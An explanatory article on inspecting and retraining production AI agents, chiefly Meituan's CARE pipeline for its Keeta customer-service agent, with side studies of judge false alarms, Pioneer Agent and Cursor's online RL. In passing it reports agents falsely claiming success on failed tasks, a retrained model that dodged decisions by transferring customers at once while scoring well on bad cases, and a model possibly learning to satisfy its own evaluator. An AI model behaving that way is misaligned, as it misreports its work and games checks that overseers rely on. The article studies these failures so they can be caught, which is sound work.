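*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan finds failures in live customer-service traffic at Keeta, its overseas food-delivery platform. An agent handles after-sales service in Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar. Customers write in several languages about missing items, cold food, late orders and refunds. The agent follows written skills and can look up orders, pay refunds or compensation, and transfer customers to human staff. The traffic changes as the business grows. In October 2026, Keeta expanded from 11 Brazilian cities to 32, according to Yicai Global's *Meituan's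 Overseas Food Delivery Business Keeta Triples Its Coverage in Brazil*.

Two models handle this traffic. GPT-5.4 ran the service first, and Meituan wants to replace it with CARE-31B, a 31-billion-parameter model that it trained from the open-weight Gemma 4. An inspection system uses an external frontier model, rather than CARE-31B itself, to check CARE-31B's conversations around the clock. Meituan later uses some of the failures the system confirms to retrain CARE-31B.

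Customer ratings don't reliably reveal these failures. Most customers don't leave a rating, and a bad one may be about a late courier or the food rather than the agent. Automatic tests also can't confirm that a whole conversation was correct.

### Why one judge score is not enough

The simplest approach would be to have an LLM judge mark each conversation as good or bad. Suppose 5% of conversations fail, and the judge catches 80% of the failures but wrongly flags 10% of the good conversations. For 1,000 conversations, that gives:

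| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the failure rate, s is the share of failures the judge catches, and f is the share of good conversations it wrongly flags. If Meituan retrained its model on every flagged conversation, most of the "corrections" would target behaviour that was fine.

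The share of wrong flags grows as failures get rarer. At the refund shop, with ten failures among 10,000 requests, the same judge would raise 8 correct flags and 999 wrong ones. When failures are this rare, reducing f matters far more than raising s. In a content moderation example from *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), 0.1% of items break a rule, and a model that wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others is still wrong in about half of its flags.

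The flags also exaggerate the failure rate, which would appear to be 13.5% instead of 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a standard correction from medical screening. A team has people label a sample of conversations, uses it to estimate s and f, and then calculates

corrected rate = (flag rate − f) / (s − f) = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05.

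This recovers how many conversations failed, but not which ones, so it gives engineers nothing to repair.

### Judge errors in production

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports false alarms on this scale at MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of teachers. Over six months, the company's judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model could not confirm 94% of them. The second model also makes mistakes, so some of those failures may have been real. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and staff had to spend time establishing that only the measurement had changed.

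MagicSchool's team rewrote the grading instructions so that only clear and serious problems counted, and chose the best model for each judge. Many of the judges now run up to five times on the same answer and raise an alert only if every run fails it. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, these changes cut flags from 4,002 to 88 and raised the share that were correct from 0.6% to 49%. The judges still caught all 570 severe failures the team had prepared as a check. The team deliberately made those failures unambiguous, so the result is weak evidence that the judges catch subtler ones.

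Requiring unanimity reduces false alarms but misses more failures. If the judge in the table ran three times and its runs were independent, it would wrongly flag 0.1% of good conversations (0.1³) and catch 51% of failures (0.8³). Repeated runs of one model aren't independent, since they tend to make the same mistakes, so false alarms would fall by less than this.

Judges can also miss most of what goes wrong. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), people read test conversations with an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch they found nine recurring problems, two of which the automatic check had caught. In a batch of 100 conversations they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the check had flagged.

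Much of this was a fault in how the developers had connected the judge. The judge noted a possible bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check that could stop a release reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The judge also had no category for mistakes with the shopping cart or order confirmation, so it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". It was weakest on errors that can be seen only by comparing several turns, such as when a customer's "confirm my order" refers to a proposal three messages earlier.

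### Freezing the cases and hiding the labels

Meituan divides the judge's task into separate decisions. It first freezes a set of finished conversations from one time window so that the cases and evidence cannot change during the inspection. The evidence for each conversation is the dialogue, the tool calls and their results, the state of the order, and the policy that applied.

The system also records where each conversation came from, including the model's name, any experiment it belonged to and any quality score it had already received. It keeps this information for audits but leaves it out of every judging prompt, because a judge that saw that another system had already failed the conversation, or that an older version of the model had produced it, could rely on that instead of examining what the agent did.

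### Choosing what to review

A screening model then gives each conversation a suspicion score between 0 and 1. It also records whether a defect is visible, how many specific places in the record support it, how likely the finding is to survive the later stages, and how much the verdict depends on evidence missing from the log. Only a conversation that does well on all four of these measures can enter the queue as a high-confidence case. A long dialogue, a low rating or repeated requests for a human can raise the score, but they aren't enough alone.

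Thorough review is slow. Jiang and colleagues give times for two inspections, 18.5 and 26 minutes, and Meituan can't afford that for every conversation. It fills its limited capacity from three groups:

- **High-scoring conversations** with strong evidence, which yield the most failures.
- **Borderline conversations** near the screening threshold, which show where the screener is unsure.
- **Exploratory conversations** with low scores or from rare situations, which can reveal new kinds of failure.

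If Meituan reviewed only the high-scoring conversations, it would keep finding the kinds of failure its screener already detects. Suppose a new payment method starts charging customers twice, and the screener hasn't learned to give those conversations high scores. Reviewers would have a chance to see the problem only in the exploratory group. A purely random sample could also catch it, but in the example above, 95% of the reviews would go to good conversations.

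The number of failures reviewers find depends heavily on how conversations are selected for review. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested two selection methods on the τ²-bench customer-service tasks, looking for "false success", in which an agent reports success although the task failed. When each method could flag 10% of the runs, a small classifier based on word patterns found 72% of the false successes, while the strongest LLM judge found 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The classifier learns from labelled runs, so it may do worse on failures unlike those in its training data. But it takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge, so a company can run it on every conversation.

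Some companies can evaluate all or nearly all of their agents' runs instead of sampling them. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that investigates faults on a cloud platform in hundreds of runs a day, each with several dozen steps. At that volume, small models on the company's own servers can evaluate every run. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents covers tens of millions of runs. OpenAI uses a model to review nearly all of them and sends only the more serious alerts to people.

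### From suspicion to a confirmed failure

For each conversation it admits, the system writes a structured record that answers six questions:

1. What did the customer ask for?
2. Which skill or procedure did the agent choose?
3. What did the agent do or promise at the important turns?
4. Did any of this break a rule?
5. Is the evidence sufficient to say so?
6. If there is a defect, what kind is it, what probably caused it, and what might fix it?

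Every conclusion must cite a specific place in the evidence. A reviewer independent of the analyst then challenges the record by checking it against Meituan's policies. If the two conflict or evidence is missing, the record goes back for correction before the reviewer gives a final verdict. A confirmed failure must also pass a last check, which requires one identifiable faulty turn, complete evidence, a valid problem category and an explicit verdict.

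Each admitted conversation finishes in one of four states:

| End state | When it applies | What the screener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | The reviewer confirms a failure and the case passes the last check | An example of a failure |
| Expected | The reviewer finds that the agent acted correctly | An example of a false alarm |
| Inconclusive | The evidence doesn't settle the question, or the case doesn't pass the last check | Nothing |
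| Failed inspection | The review or the software behind it breaks down | Nothing |

Only conversations in the "bad" state can lead to retraining. Keeping the last two states separate from "expected" prevents the common mistake of counting anything the system couldn't check as a pass. If the review software went down for an afternoon, a system that made this mistake would train its screener to classify that afternoon's failures as good behaviour.

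One of the two inspections with published details shows why the second opinion matters. A frustrated customer in Saudi Arabia wanted a refund for an order cancelled because the courier was late. The agent never gave a refund status, and the app suggested an order from a different merchant. The first review rejected the analysis. After a correction, a second review concluded that the agent had done the right thing, because the tool that identifies the customer's order had returned nothing and the skill then allows the agent only to ask the customer to pick the order.

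### What the confirmed-bad rate measures

The inspection's main figure is

confirmed-bad rate = confirmed failures / all conversations in the frozen set.

The denominator includes conversations that nobody reviewed in depth. Dividing by only the reviewed conversations would give a much higher number, but it would be a poor measure of the service, since the system chose most of them because they looked suspicious.

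Suppose a window has 10,000 conversations, of which 500 fail. The system can review 300 conversations and confirms 180 failures, so the confirmed-bad rate is 1.8%, although the true rate is 5%. The other 320 failures either never entered the queue or were judged inconclusive, so the rate leaves them out. If all the confirmed failures are real, the confirmed-bad rate is a lower bound on the true rate. A few wrong confirmations wouldn't change this in practice, since the rate would be too high only if they outnumbered the missed failures.

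The figure can also rise without any change in the agent if the company reviews more conversations or uses a better screener. For example, if Meituan doubled its capacity to 600 reviews and confirmed 250 failures, the rate would rise to 2.5%. Jiang and colleagues therefore use the live rate only as a monitoring signal and compare versions of the model on a fixed set of test conversations.

The exploratory group could support a rough estimate of how many failures the inspection misses. Suppose the 300 reviews include 50 conversations drawn at random from 9,000 with low scores, and one of the 50 is a failure. That would suggest about 180 failures among the 9,000, but a second failure in the sample would double the estimate. A trustworthy figure would need a larger random sample, labelled by people. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet reported how their rate compares with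 human judgements in the platform's languages.

### Deciding what to repair

Meituan attributes each confirmed failure to a cause before anyone acts on it, because the model isn't always at fault. A model retrained on failures caused by a broken tool might learn to work around it, then behave oddly once engineers fix the tool.

The attribution stage collects the full trajectory with its tool results, and the skill, prompt and tool definitions that the model received, including recent changes to them. It also checks whether the model's training covered similar situations and which version of the judge reviewed the case. It then looks for one of five causes:

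| Cause | Typical evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model repeats the mistake with the same input and working tools | The case becomes training material |
| Policy or prompt | The instructions are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Their owners revise them |
| Tool or harness | The software sends a request to the wrong place or in the wrong form | Engineers repair the software |
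| Judge | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviews disagree | Meituan recalibrates the judge and discards the label |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Operators restore the service, and the case gets no quality label |

Who&When's labels name an agent and a step, so they would have left no way to record that the judge itself was wrong. Being able to record this is important for a company that acts automatically on its judge's findings, since MagicSchool's experience shows how many of them can be wrong.

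A failure that appears the day after a skill changes may have nothing to do with the change. Where possible, Meituan replays the conversation and varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the failure also occurs with the old instructions, the new ones are unlikely to be the cause. When replay can't isolate a single cause, Meituan keeps the case labelled with several causes or as "unknown" and holds it back from training.

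When the model caused the failure, the stage also records the decision where the model went wrong, the policy that applied at the time, and advice on what the model should have done. The advice may use only information that the model had at that point. For example, if a tool's output showed only that a courier had not yet collected the food, the advice should be to stop claiming that the restaurant is still cooking it. The advice should not supply the order's true status from a later message.

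Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the attribution is right, and they note that its errors carry over into training. Live traffic has no labels for faulty steps to check it against. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* has the same problem, and reports only that the steps its judges picked looked plausible in a preliminary manual check and stayed largely the same when the judge model changed.

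### A conversation about the wrong order

On 1 August 2026, another customer in Saudi Arabia wrote that they had paid for an order that the app never confirmed. The first version of CARE-31B handled the conversation. It asked the customer to select the order, as the skill requires, and the app suggested one from a restaurant that Jiang and colleagues call Merchant B.

The customer replied that the order was from Merchant A. The agent nevertheless looked up the Merchant B order and reported that the courier had delivered it and that it had no refund request. The customer objected that they meant a new order, for desserts from Merchant A. The agent acknowledged this, but the confirmation card that followed still showed the Merchant B order. The customer clicked to confirm it, perhaps without noticing. The agent then checked the Merchant B order again and passed the customer to a human. By then,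 the agent had spent five and a half minutes and made eight tool calls without looking up the Merchant A order.

The reviewer confirmed the failure on the first attempt, with high confidence, and placed the first error at the agent's report on the Merchant B order. The skill forbids the agent from reusing an order's result after the customer has said the order is the wrong one, but the agent did so later in the conversation.

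This is close to the refund agent's mistake but much easier to detect, because the customer named the merchant and the contradiction is in the record. The refund run contains no such contradiction, so a screener that requires visible evidence might well have ranked it low. Meituan's rule that customers must pick the order themselves would also help in the refund case, because the record would show that the agent broke the rule by choosing for them.

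The cause of the failure is less clear. The tool that identifies the customer's order returned the Merchant B order three times, including just before the agent's first error. The card may therefore have resulted from the software's stored data as well as the model's decision. Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause, but replaying the conversation could help. Engineers could restart it just before the first error and make the tool return no order. If the agent then asked the customer to choose, the outdated result would be a cause. They could also keep the outdated result and try another model. If that model noticed that the customer had named a different merchant, CARE-31B could have avoided the error too. Both tests might succeed, which would mean that the tool needs repair and the model has a weakness.

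## How Meituan retrains its agent on attributed failures

Failures that Meituan attributes to the model can become training examples for CARE-31B. Jiang and colleagues report five rounds of this retraining, which took the model from version V0 to V5. Meituan created V0 by training Gemma 4 to imitate roughly 15,000 logged conversations from its existing service.

Imitation taught the model the company's procedures, and V0 passed 93.0% of simulated customer cases, compared with 79.0% for Gemma 4 without this training. But inspectors confirmed failures in more of V0's simulated conversations than the untrained model's (6.42% compared with 5.59%). Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that copying good conversations doesn't show a model how to avoid the errors it makes when it acts on its own. The later rounds train the model on those errors.

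### From a failed conversation to a training example

Most of a failed conversation is poor training material, because everything after the first mistake is partly a reaction to it. Meituan therefore reduces each failure to a single decision. For the refund run, the procedure would look like this:

1. Find the model's first wrong decision, here the request for the policy on order 1041, and cut the run there.
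2. Keep the exact input the model had at that moment, including the customer's message, the two orders, the tool definitions and the written policy.
3. Have an outside model, GPT-5.6-Sol, read the diagnosis and write the smallest change that makes the decision acceptable.
4. Have an independent verifier accept or reject this repair.

Like the advice in the diagnosis, the repair may rely only on what was in the model's input. In the refund run, the input didn't show which order contained the headphones, so under Meituan's rule the repair would have to be a question to the customer. Changing order 1041 to 1187 would require knowing how the run ended, and training on that change would teach the model to guess.

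Meituan cuts each run at the earliest unacceptable decision, which isn't always the decisive error. A strict reader might cut the refund run at the wrong purchase month. The verifier should then reject the repair, because a repair also has to correct the problem the inspection found. If the earliest fault is in a tool, the case goes to the engineers, even if the model made mistakes later. Meituan would therefore exclude the Merchant B conversation from training if it traced the first error to the tool that returned the wrong order.

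Code first checks that the repair changes only one decision and that any tool call has a valid form. The verifier then judges several points separately, such as whether the model was at fault and whether the repair follows the policy, and rejects the repair if any of them fails. Approval means only that the new decision is acceptable, because nobody reruns the conversation with the repair in place to see how it would have ended.

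Some failures recur many times with nearly identical repairs, so Meituan typically keeps at most two examples of each situation in which a customer repeatedly asks for a human, and at most five of each pattern of formulaic sympathy. The last round used 280 examples.

These examples come from periods with different policies. Each repair follows the policy in force when the failure occurred, and the input includes that policy. If the refund shop later cut its limit from 30 days to 14, an old example would still train the model to apply whichever limit is in its instructions. Jiang and colleagues argue for this benefit but haven't tested whether a new version of the model still follows an older policy when it receives one.

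### One model as teacher and student

Meituan uses on-policy self-distillation instead of training the model to reproduce each repair word for word. In distillation, a student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher model, which is usually larger. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used one model for both roles, giving the teacher a maths problem with a worked solution and the student only the problem. "On-policy" means that the training compares the two on text the student has just written, not on a fixed text.

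In Meituan's version, the student receives the input from the moment of the mistake and generates a new decision. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round, receives the same input plus the diagnosis and the verified repair. At each token of the student's decision, the teacher only computes its own probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Because the student isn't given the diagnosis, it has to learn to make the better choice from the ordinary input.

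Suppose a single token settles whether the refund agent goes ahead with order 1041 or asks the customer a question:

| | Order 1041 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 80% | 20% |
| Teacher, having seen the diagnosis | 10% | 90% |

The loss at this token, which training tries to reduce, is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) ≈ 1.15.

If training moves the student to 30% and 70%, the loss falls to about 0.12. At tokens where the diagnosis makes no difference, the student's and teacher's probabilities match and the loss is close to zero, so training has little effect on the rest of the reply.

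Real models choose among many thousands of tokens. Meituan uses only the 32 that the teacher considers most likely:

loss at one token = max(0, sum over these 32 tokens of q × [ln q − ln p]),

where q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's. The total loss is the average over all the tokens the student wrote. Because the sum leaves out the unlikely tokens, it can become negative when the student puts more probability on the 32 tokens than the teacher does. The floor at zero stops training from pushing the student further in that direction.

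### The release test

Meituan's release test uses simulated customers, so the right outcome is known, unlike in live traffic. A program generates the cases from the current policy and aims to cover each point where a fact changes the correct decision. For example, in two cases a customer says that an order never arrived, but the order is still on its way in one and recorded as delivered in the other. An agent that answers without looking up the order can't handle both correctly.

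A language model plays the customer and is given only the information a real customer would see. It disputes the delivery only after the agent or the app reports that the order arrived. Separate software tracks the order's state and carries out refunds and cancellations, so if the agent claims to have paid a refund without issuing one, the order's state does not change. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, do nothing the policy forbids and leave the order in the right state.

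This test could catch the refund failure, because whoever sets up the case decides which order contains the headphones. But one of the cases would have to involve a customer with two orders.

A conversation can reach the right outcome and still contain a bad reply, so Meituan also inspects the simulated conversations in the same way as live ones. The share with a confirmed failure is the bad-case rate. The combined score gives both results equal weight:

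combined score = ½ × [share of cases passed + (100 − bad-case rate)].

V5 scores ½ × [94.10 + (100 − 1.97)] ≈ 96.07. GPT-5.4, the model Meituan wants to replace, scores 96.10, with a pass rate of 96.80% and a bad-case rate of 4.60%. With 559 cases, changing one result for one case moves the score by 0.09 points, which is more than the gap between the two models.

A candidate must score at least as high as the deployed version. It then serves part of the live traffic while GPT-5.4 serves the rest, and a person decides whether to release it. The previous version remains available as a fallback.

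### Results for six versions

Jiang and colleagues scored every version on the same 559 simulated cases. Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings that were four or five stars out of five. The last column compares satisfaction with that of GPT-5.4 in the same period.

| Version | In service, 2026 | Cases passed | Bad-case rate | Combined score | Satisfaction gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
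| GPT-5.4 | – | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |
| V0 | 30 July – 11 August | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 11–18 August | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 18–27 August | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 27 August – 4 September | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 10–24 September | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 5–15 October | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The bad-case rate fell almost entirely in the first and last rounds, and stayed between 4.1% and 4.7% from V1 to V4. The combined score rose every round, but the satisfaction gap widened from V0 to V1. Meituan still built V2 on V1, so it can't have required parity with GPT-5.4 in the online comparison at that stage.

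Jiang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the offline results. If the cases are independent, the approximate 95% intervals for the bad-case rate are:

- **V0:** 4.7% to 8.8%
- **V4:** 2.8% to 6.1%
- **V5:** 1.1% to 3.5%
- **GPT-5.4:** 3.2% to 6.7%

V5's rate is based on 11 bad cases. Its improvement over V0 is too large to be due to chance, and its lead over GPT-5.4 probably is too, if the inspectors treated both models alike.

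The online evidence is weaker because few customers leave ratings. The published p-values for the satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 imply 95% intervals of roughly −8.7 to −0.4 points for V0 (p = 0.03), −3.2 to +3.9 for V4 (p = 0.85) and −3.0 to +6.4 for V5 (p = 0.47). V0 was probably worse than GPT-5.4, while V5 could be somewhat worse or clearly better. By topic, V5 was 4.3 points ahead on late deliveries and 3.3 points behind on refunds and compensation, but these figures come from even fewer ratings.

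The gains in speed and cost are clearer. V5's median reply time was 27.7% shorter than GPT-5.4's, and its mean was 18.4% shorter. Moving all traffic to V5 would cut the serving cost per service order by 70.5%, and moving half would cut it by 35.8%. The cost of running the model alone would fall by 92.8%, but the total would fall less because some machine costs are the same whichever model Meituan uses. The calculation leaves out research and additional operations staff, and its listed components don't include the outside model that inspects conversations and writes repairs, so the full saving is smaller.

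### What happened with other training methods

In the last round, Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of training V4 on the same 280 examples. Imitation trains the model to copy the repair. Preference training makes the repair more likely relative to the original mistake. The self-distillation runs differ in how they calculate the loss. The "reverse" form weights tokens by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

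| Training | Cases passed | Bad-case rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (V4) | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 |
| Imitation | No usable model | – | – |
| Preference training | 15.1% | 1.88% | 56.61 |
| Self-distillation, reverse, 128 tokens | 90.9% | 1.79% | 94.56 |
| Self-distillation, 128 tokens, with floor | 93.0% | 2.87% | 95.07 |
| Self-distillation, 128 tokens, no floor | 94.1% | 2.50% | 95.80 |
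| Self-distillation, 32 tokens, with floor (V5) | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 |

After imitation training, the model made tool calls without stopping, and the researchers abandoned the approach after testing it on one case. Preference training produced a model that handed customers to a human in its first turn. This model had few bad cases because it made few decisions, so it would have beaten V5 if Meituan had judged candidates by the bad-case rate alone.

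Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the small number of examples. Training on a few hundred fixed texts does not constrain the model's behaviour on other inputs, whereas a self-distillation teacher mostly agrees with the student. Imitation had worked for V0 with about fifty times as much data. The paper reports only one result for each of the two failed methods, so gentler training settings or a mix of repairs and ordinary conversations might have prevented the collapse.

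Self-distillation wasn't automatically safe either. All four runs passed fewer cases than V4, and two had combined scores too low for release. The four runs are hard to rank against each other because their bad-case counts range only from 10 to 16 and come from separate reviews, some of which never passed their final check.

The loss of passed cases could be an early sign of forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation to train a model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. Its maths score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first stage but had fallen back to 34.4% after the last. A reinforcement learning method improved less at first but kept its gains. They also found that updating the teacher at every training step could make the model collapse, while updating it periodically and freezing it in between worked better. Meituan freezes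 one teacher per round, which resembles the more stable option. Its rounds also stay within customer service, so the model may have less to forget. From V3 to V5 the model lost only about seven passed cases, which could be chance.

### How much of the gain comes from retraining

Engineers also changed the harness between versions, sometimes to fix faults. Each change reached CARE-31B and GPT-5.4 at the same time, so comparing their satisfaction within one period remains fair. But Jiang and colleagues accept that they can't credit the model alone for the trend from V0 to V5. Some harness repairs came from failures in CARE-31B's own conversations and may have helped it more than GPT-5.4. Policies and the mix of customer requests also changed.

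V5 was also the best of four candidates on the same 559 cases used for its published score, so that score is probably slightly inflated. Picking the best candidate doesn't explain the whole improvement in the bad-case rate, since even the candidate with the most bad cases had 16, compared with V4's 23.

A larger concern is that an outside model finds the failures, diagnoses them and proposes the repairs, and the same inspection procedure then determines the bad-case rate. Meituan keeps training cases and test cases separate, but V5 may still have learned to avoid whatever the procedure flags, including things customers don't mind. Customer ratings, which don't depend on the procedure, show no reliable difference between V5 and GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because the model supplies its own experience and acts as its own teacher, but they acknowledge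 that it isn't autonomous. Without a strong outside model, Meituan would need another source of diagnoses and repairs.

The release test uses simulated customers, and Jiang and colleagues haven't measured how closely these resemble real ones. They also don't yet know how well a deployed version adapts to rules written after its training, which matters because a policy can change the day after a release.

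### Whether the teacher needs the right diagnosis

The experiments don't show how much the diagnosis itself contributes. Meituan could test this by giving the teacher a diagnosis from a different conversation, or only a general warning that the last attempt went wrong.

In mathematics, it sometimes matters little whether the extra information is correct. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave solutions from a stronger model to the teacher. On text problems, the student gained 1.95 points whether the solutions were correct or not. On problems with images, it gained 3.69 points with correct solutions and 2.98 with incorrect ones. The solutions still had to be relevant, since a solution to a different problem gave a much weaker training signal.

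Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* that a 1.7-billion-parameter model still made much of its usual gain when they removed the solution altogether. In that experiment the teacher reasoned at length while the student answered directly, so the two differed even without a solution. They point out that the loss starts at zero if the teacher and student have the same prompt, settings and weights. Meituan's teacher differs from its student only in the added text, so at the start of a round the whole signal must come from that text. The text could still work partly by making the teacher more cautious in general.

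These findings may not carry over to customer service. Radevski and colleagues found that correct and incorrect solutions had nearly the same effect on most tokens, and that their effects differed mainly near the end of the student's text, where the answer is. Most of their students' texts reached the length limit before giving an answer. A customer-service decision can depend on a few tokens, such as an order number, and a wrong diagnosis could point the model to the wrong order. Until Meituan runs such a test, its results are evidence that the procedure works as a whole, but not that its diagnoses are accurate.

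### Pioneer Agent: retraining small models

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar loop for small models with one narrow job, such as sorting customer requests by topic. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads logs in which a person or an automatic grader has marked the errors and supplied the right answers. It groups the failures by likely cause and sets aside those that training can't fix, such as ambiguous requests. It then writes new inputs to test whether the deployed model has each suspected weakness.

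The training set combines corrected failures with similar-looking inputs that need a different answer. If the model was already trained for the task, the agent adds back some of the old data to limit forgetting. The agent always retrains from the original base model, so all of the model's task-specific training comes from the current dataset, and a team can undo a bad round by restoring the previous one. Meituan instead starts each round from the previous version of the model, so V5 may still have unwanted effects from earlier rounds.

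In one test, a model sorted 2,999 requests into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. The failures included 40 questions about flight status. The model had filed 39 of them under "time", apparently because they began with "how long". Pioneer Agent built 1,254 training examples. The retrained model got 450 of the 453 failures right, and got one wrong out of 198 requests that the old model had handled correctly. One of the three remaining errors was a wrong label in the benchmark. When Pioneer Agent added 17 examples for the other two, accuracy on the failures fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the agent restored the earlier model. The run cost about $3.50.

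The paper's summary describes this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the first figure covers all requests and the second covers only the earlier failures. The training set also included corrected versions of those failures, so the result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle new requests.

A second test measured performance on separate requests. Atreja and colleagues simulated three waves of maths questions in which 15%, 25% and then 40% of the logs were harmful to learn from. In one, "bought" had been changed to "didn't buy" but the reference answer stayed the same. Pioneer Agent filtered out the harmful logs and raised accuracy from 75.9% to 81.2%, while retraining on everything ended at 64.7%. The method that retrained on everything also trained on some wrong corrections and couldn't return to an earlier model. In another comparison, where every example had a correct label, Pioneer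 Agent reached 72.2% and training only on clean examples reached 71.2%, a difference of about six of the 572 questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out harmful examples.

Pioneer Agent's rule for accepting a new model is stricter than Meituan's. It allows at most two regressions on requests the old model handled correctly, however many failures the new one fixes. V5 would probably have failed this rule, because it passed six fewer simulated cases than V4. It was acceptable under Meituan's combined score because it also had 12 fewer bad cases. A strict limit works well for a classifier, which normally gives the same answer to the same input. In a simulated conversation, both the agent and the customer can behave differently each time, so a team would have to run each case several times to tell a regression from chance.

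## How Cursor trains Composer on user reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI agents. Unlike Meituan, which diagnoses each failure before training on it, Cursor has trained an agent on live use without identifying the faulty step. Composer, the model behind the agent, reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. Cursor records what the developer does next and trains the model towards behaviour that gets better reactions.

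In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described this method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more or less likely depending on a numerical reward. Each cycle has five stages:

1. Cursor serves the current version of the model to users through Auto, a setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.
2. The editor records users' reactions, and Cursor's software converts billions of tokens of interactions into rewards.
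3. Cursor adjusts all the model's weights according to these rewards.
4. It tests the new version for regressions. One of the tests is CursorBench, a set of ambiguous coding tasks taken from real Cursor sessions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Jackson and colleagues don't publish the reward formula, though they say part of it depends on the edits the model makes.

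A model can learn this way without a diagnosis because the errors in each reward tend to cancel out over many runs. Suppose the refund shop trained its agent on customers' reactions. A complaint would make every step of that run slightly less likely, including the correct policy lookup. But the agent also looks up the policy in runs that please customers, so the lookup would become little less likely overall. Choosing an order without asking would lead to complaints more often, so it would gradually become rarer.

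### Tab, the earlier and simpler case

Cursor first used user reactions to train Tab, a model that predicts a developer's next edit and suggests it. The developer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Because poor suggestions distract developers, it also has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the developer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

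0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained to maximise the reward makes no suggestion below that point. Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. The benefit would mainly be fewer interruptions.

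### Why Cursor needs fresh data and a lot of it

Training on rewards relies on a formula for how to change the model's weights:

direction of change = average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. The gradient ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. A positive reward makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

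The formula holds only for on-policy data, which comes from the model that Cursor is training. Suppose Composer asks too few questions, and users react well when it does ask. One update makes Composer ask more often. If the next update used the same data, it would push the model to ask still more, even if the new version already asked enough. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of overshooting as a reason to keep the data on-policy. Cursor therefore has to deploy each version and collect new reactions before training the next one. For Tab, deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

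User reactions are also noisy. A developer may delete good code because the plan has changed, or keep bad code without reading it. Suppose one way of handling a request satisfies 50% of users and another satisfies 51%. If Cursor sees n interactions of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n).

With 200 interactions of each kind, this is 5 percentage points, which would hide a one-point difference. With 20,000 of each, it is half a point, and the difference starts to become detectable. The refund shop, with 10,000 requests a day, would need four days to collect that many, without changing its model during that time. Meituan's last training round used only 280 diagnosed examples, so diagnosis can partly make up for low traffic.

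### Results for Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three improved, but the first two only slightly. If the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is a relative change, a starting rate of 10% of interactions would fall to about 9.7%. The article doesn't give starting rates, sample sizes, confidence intervals or the number of training cycles that produced the gains.

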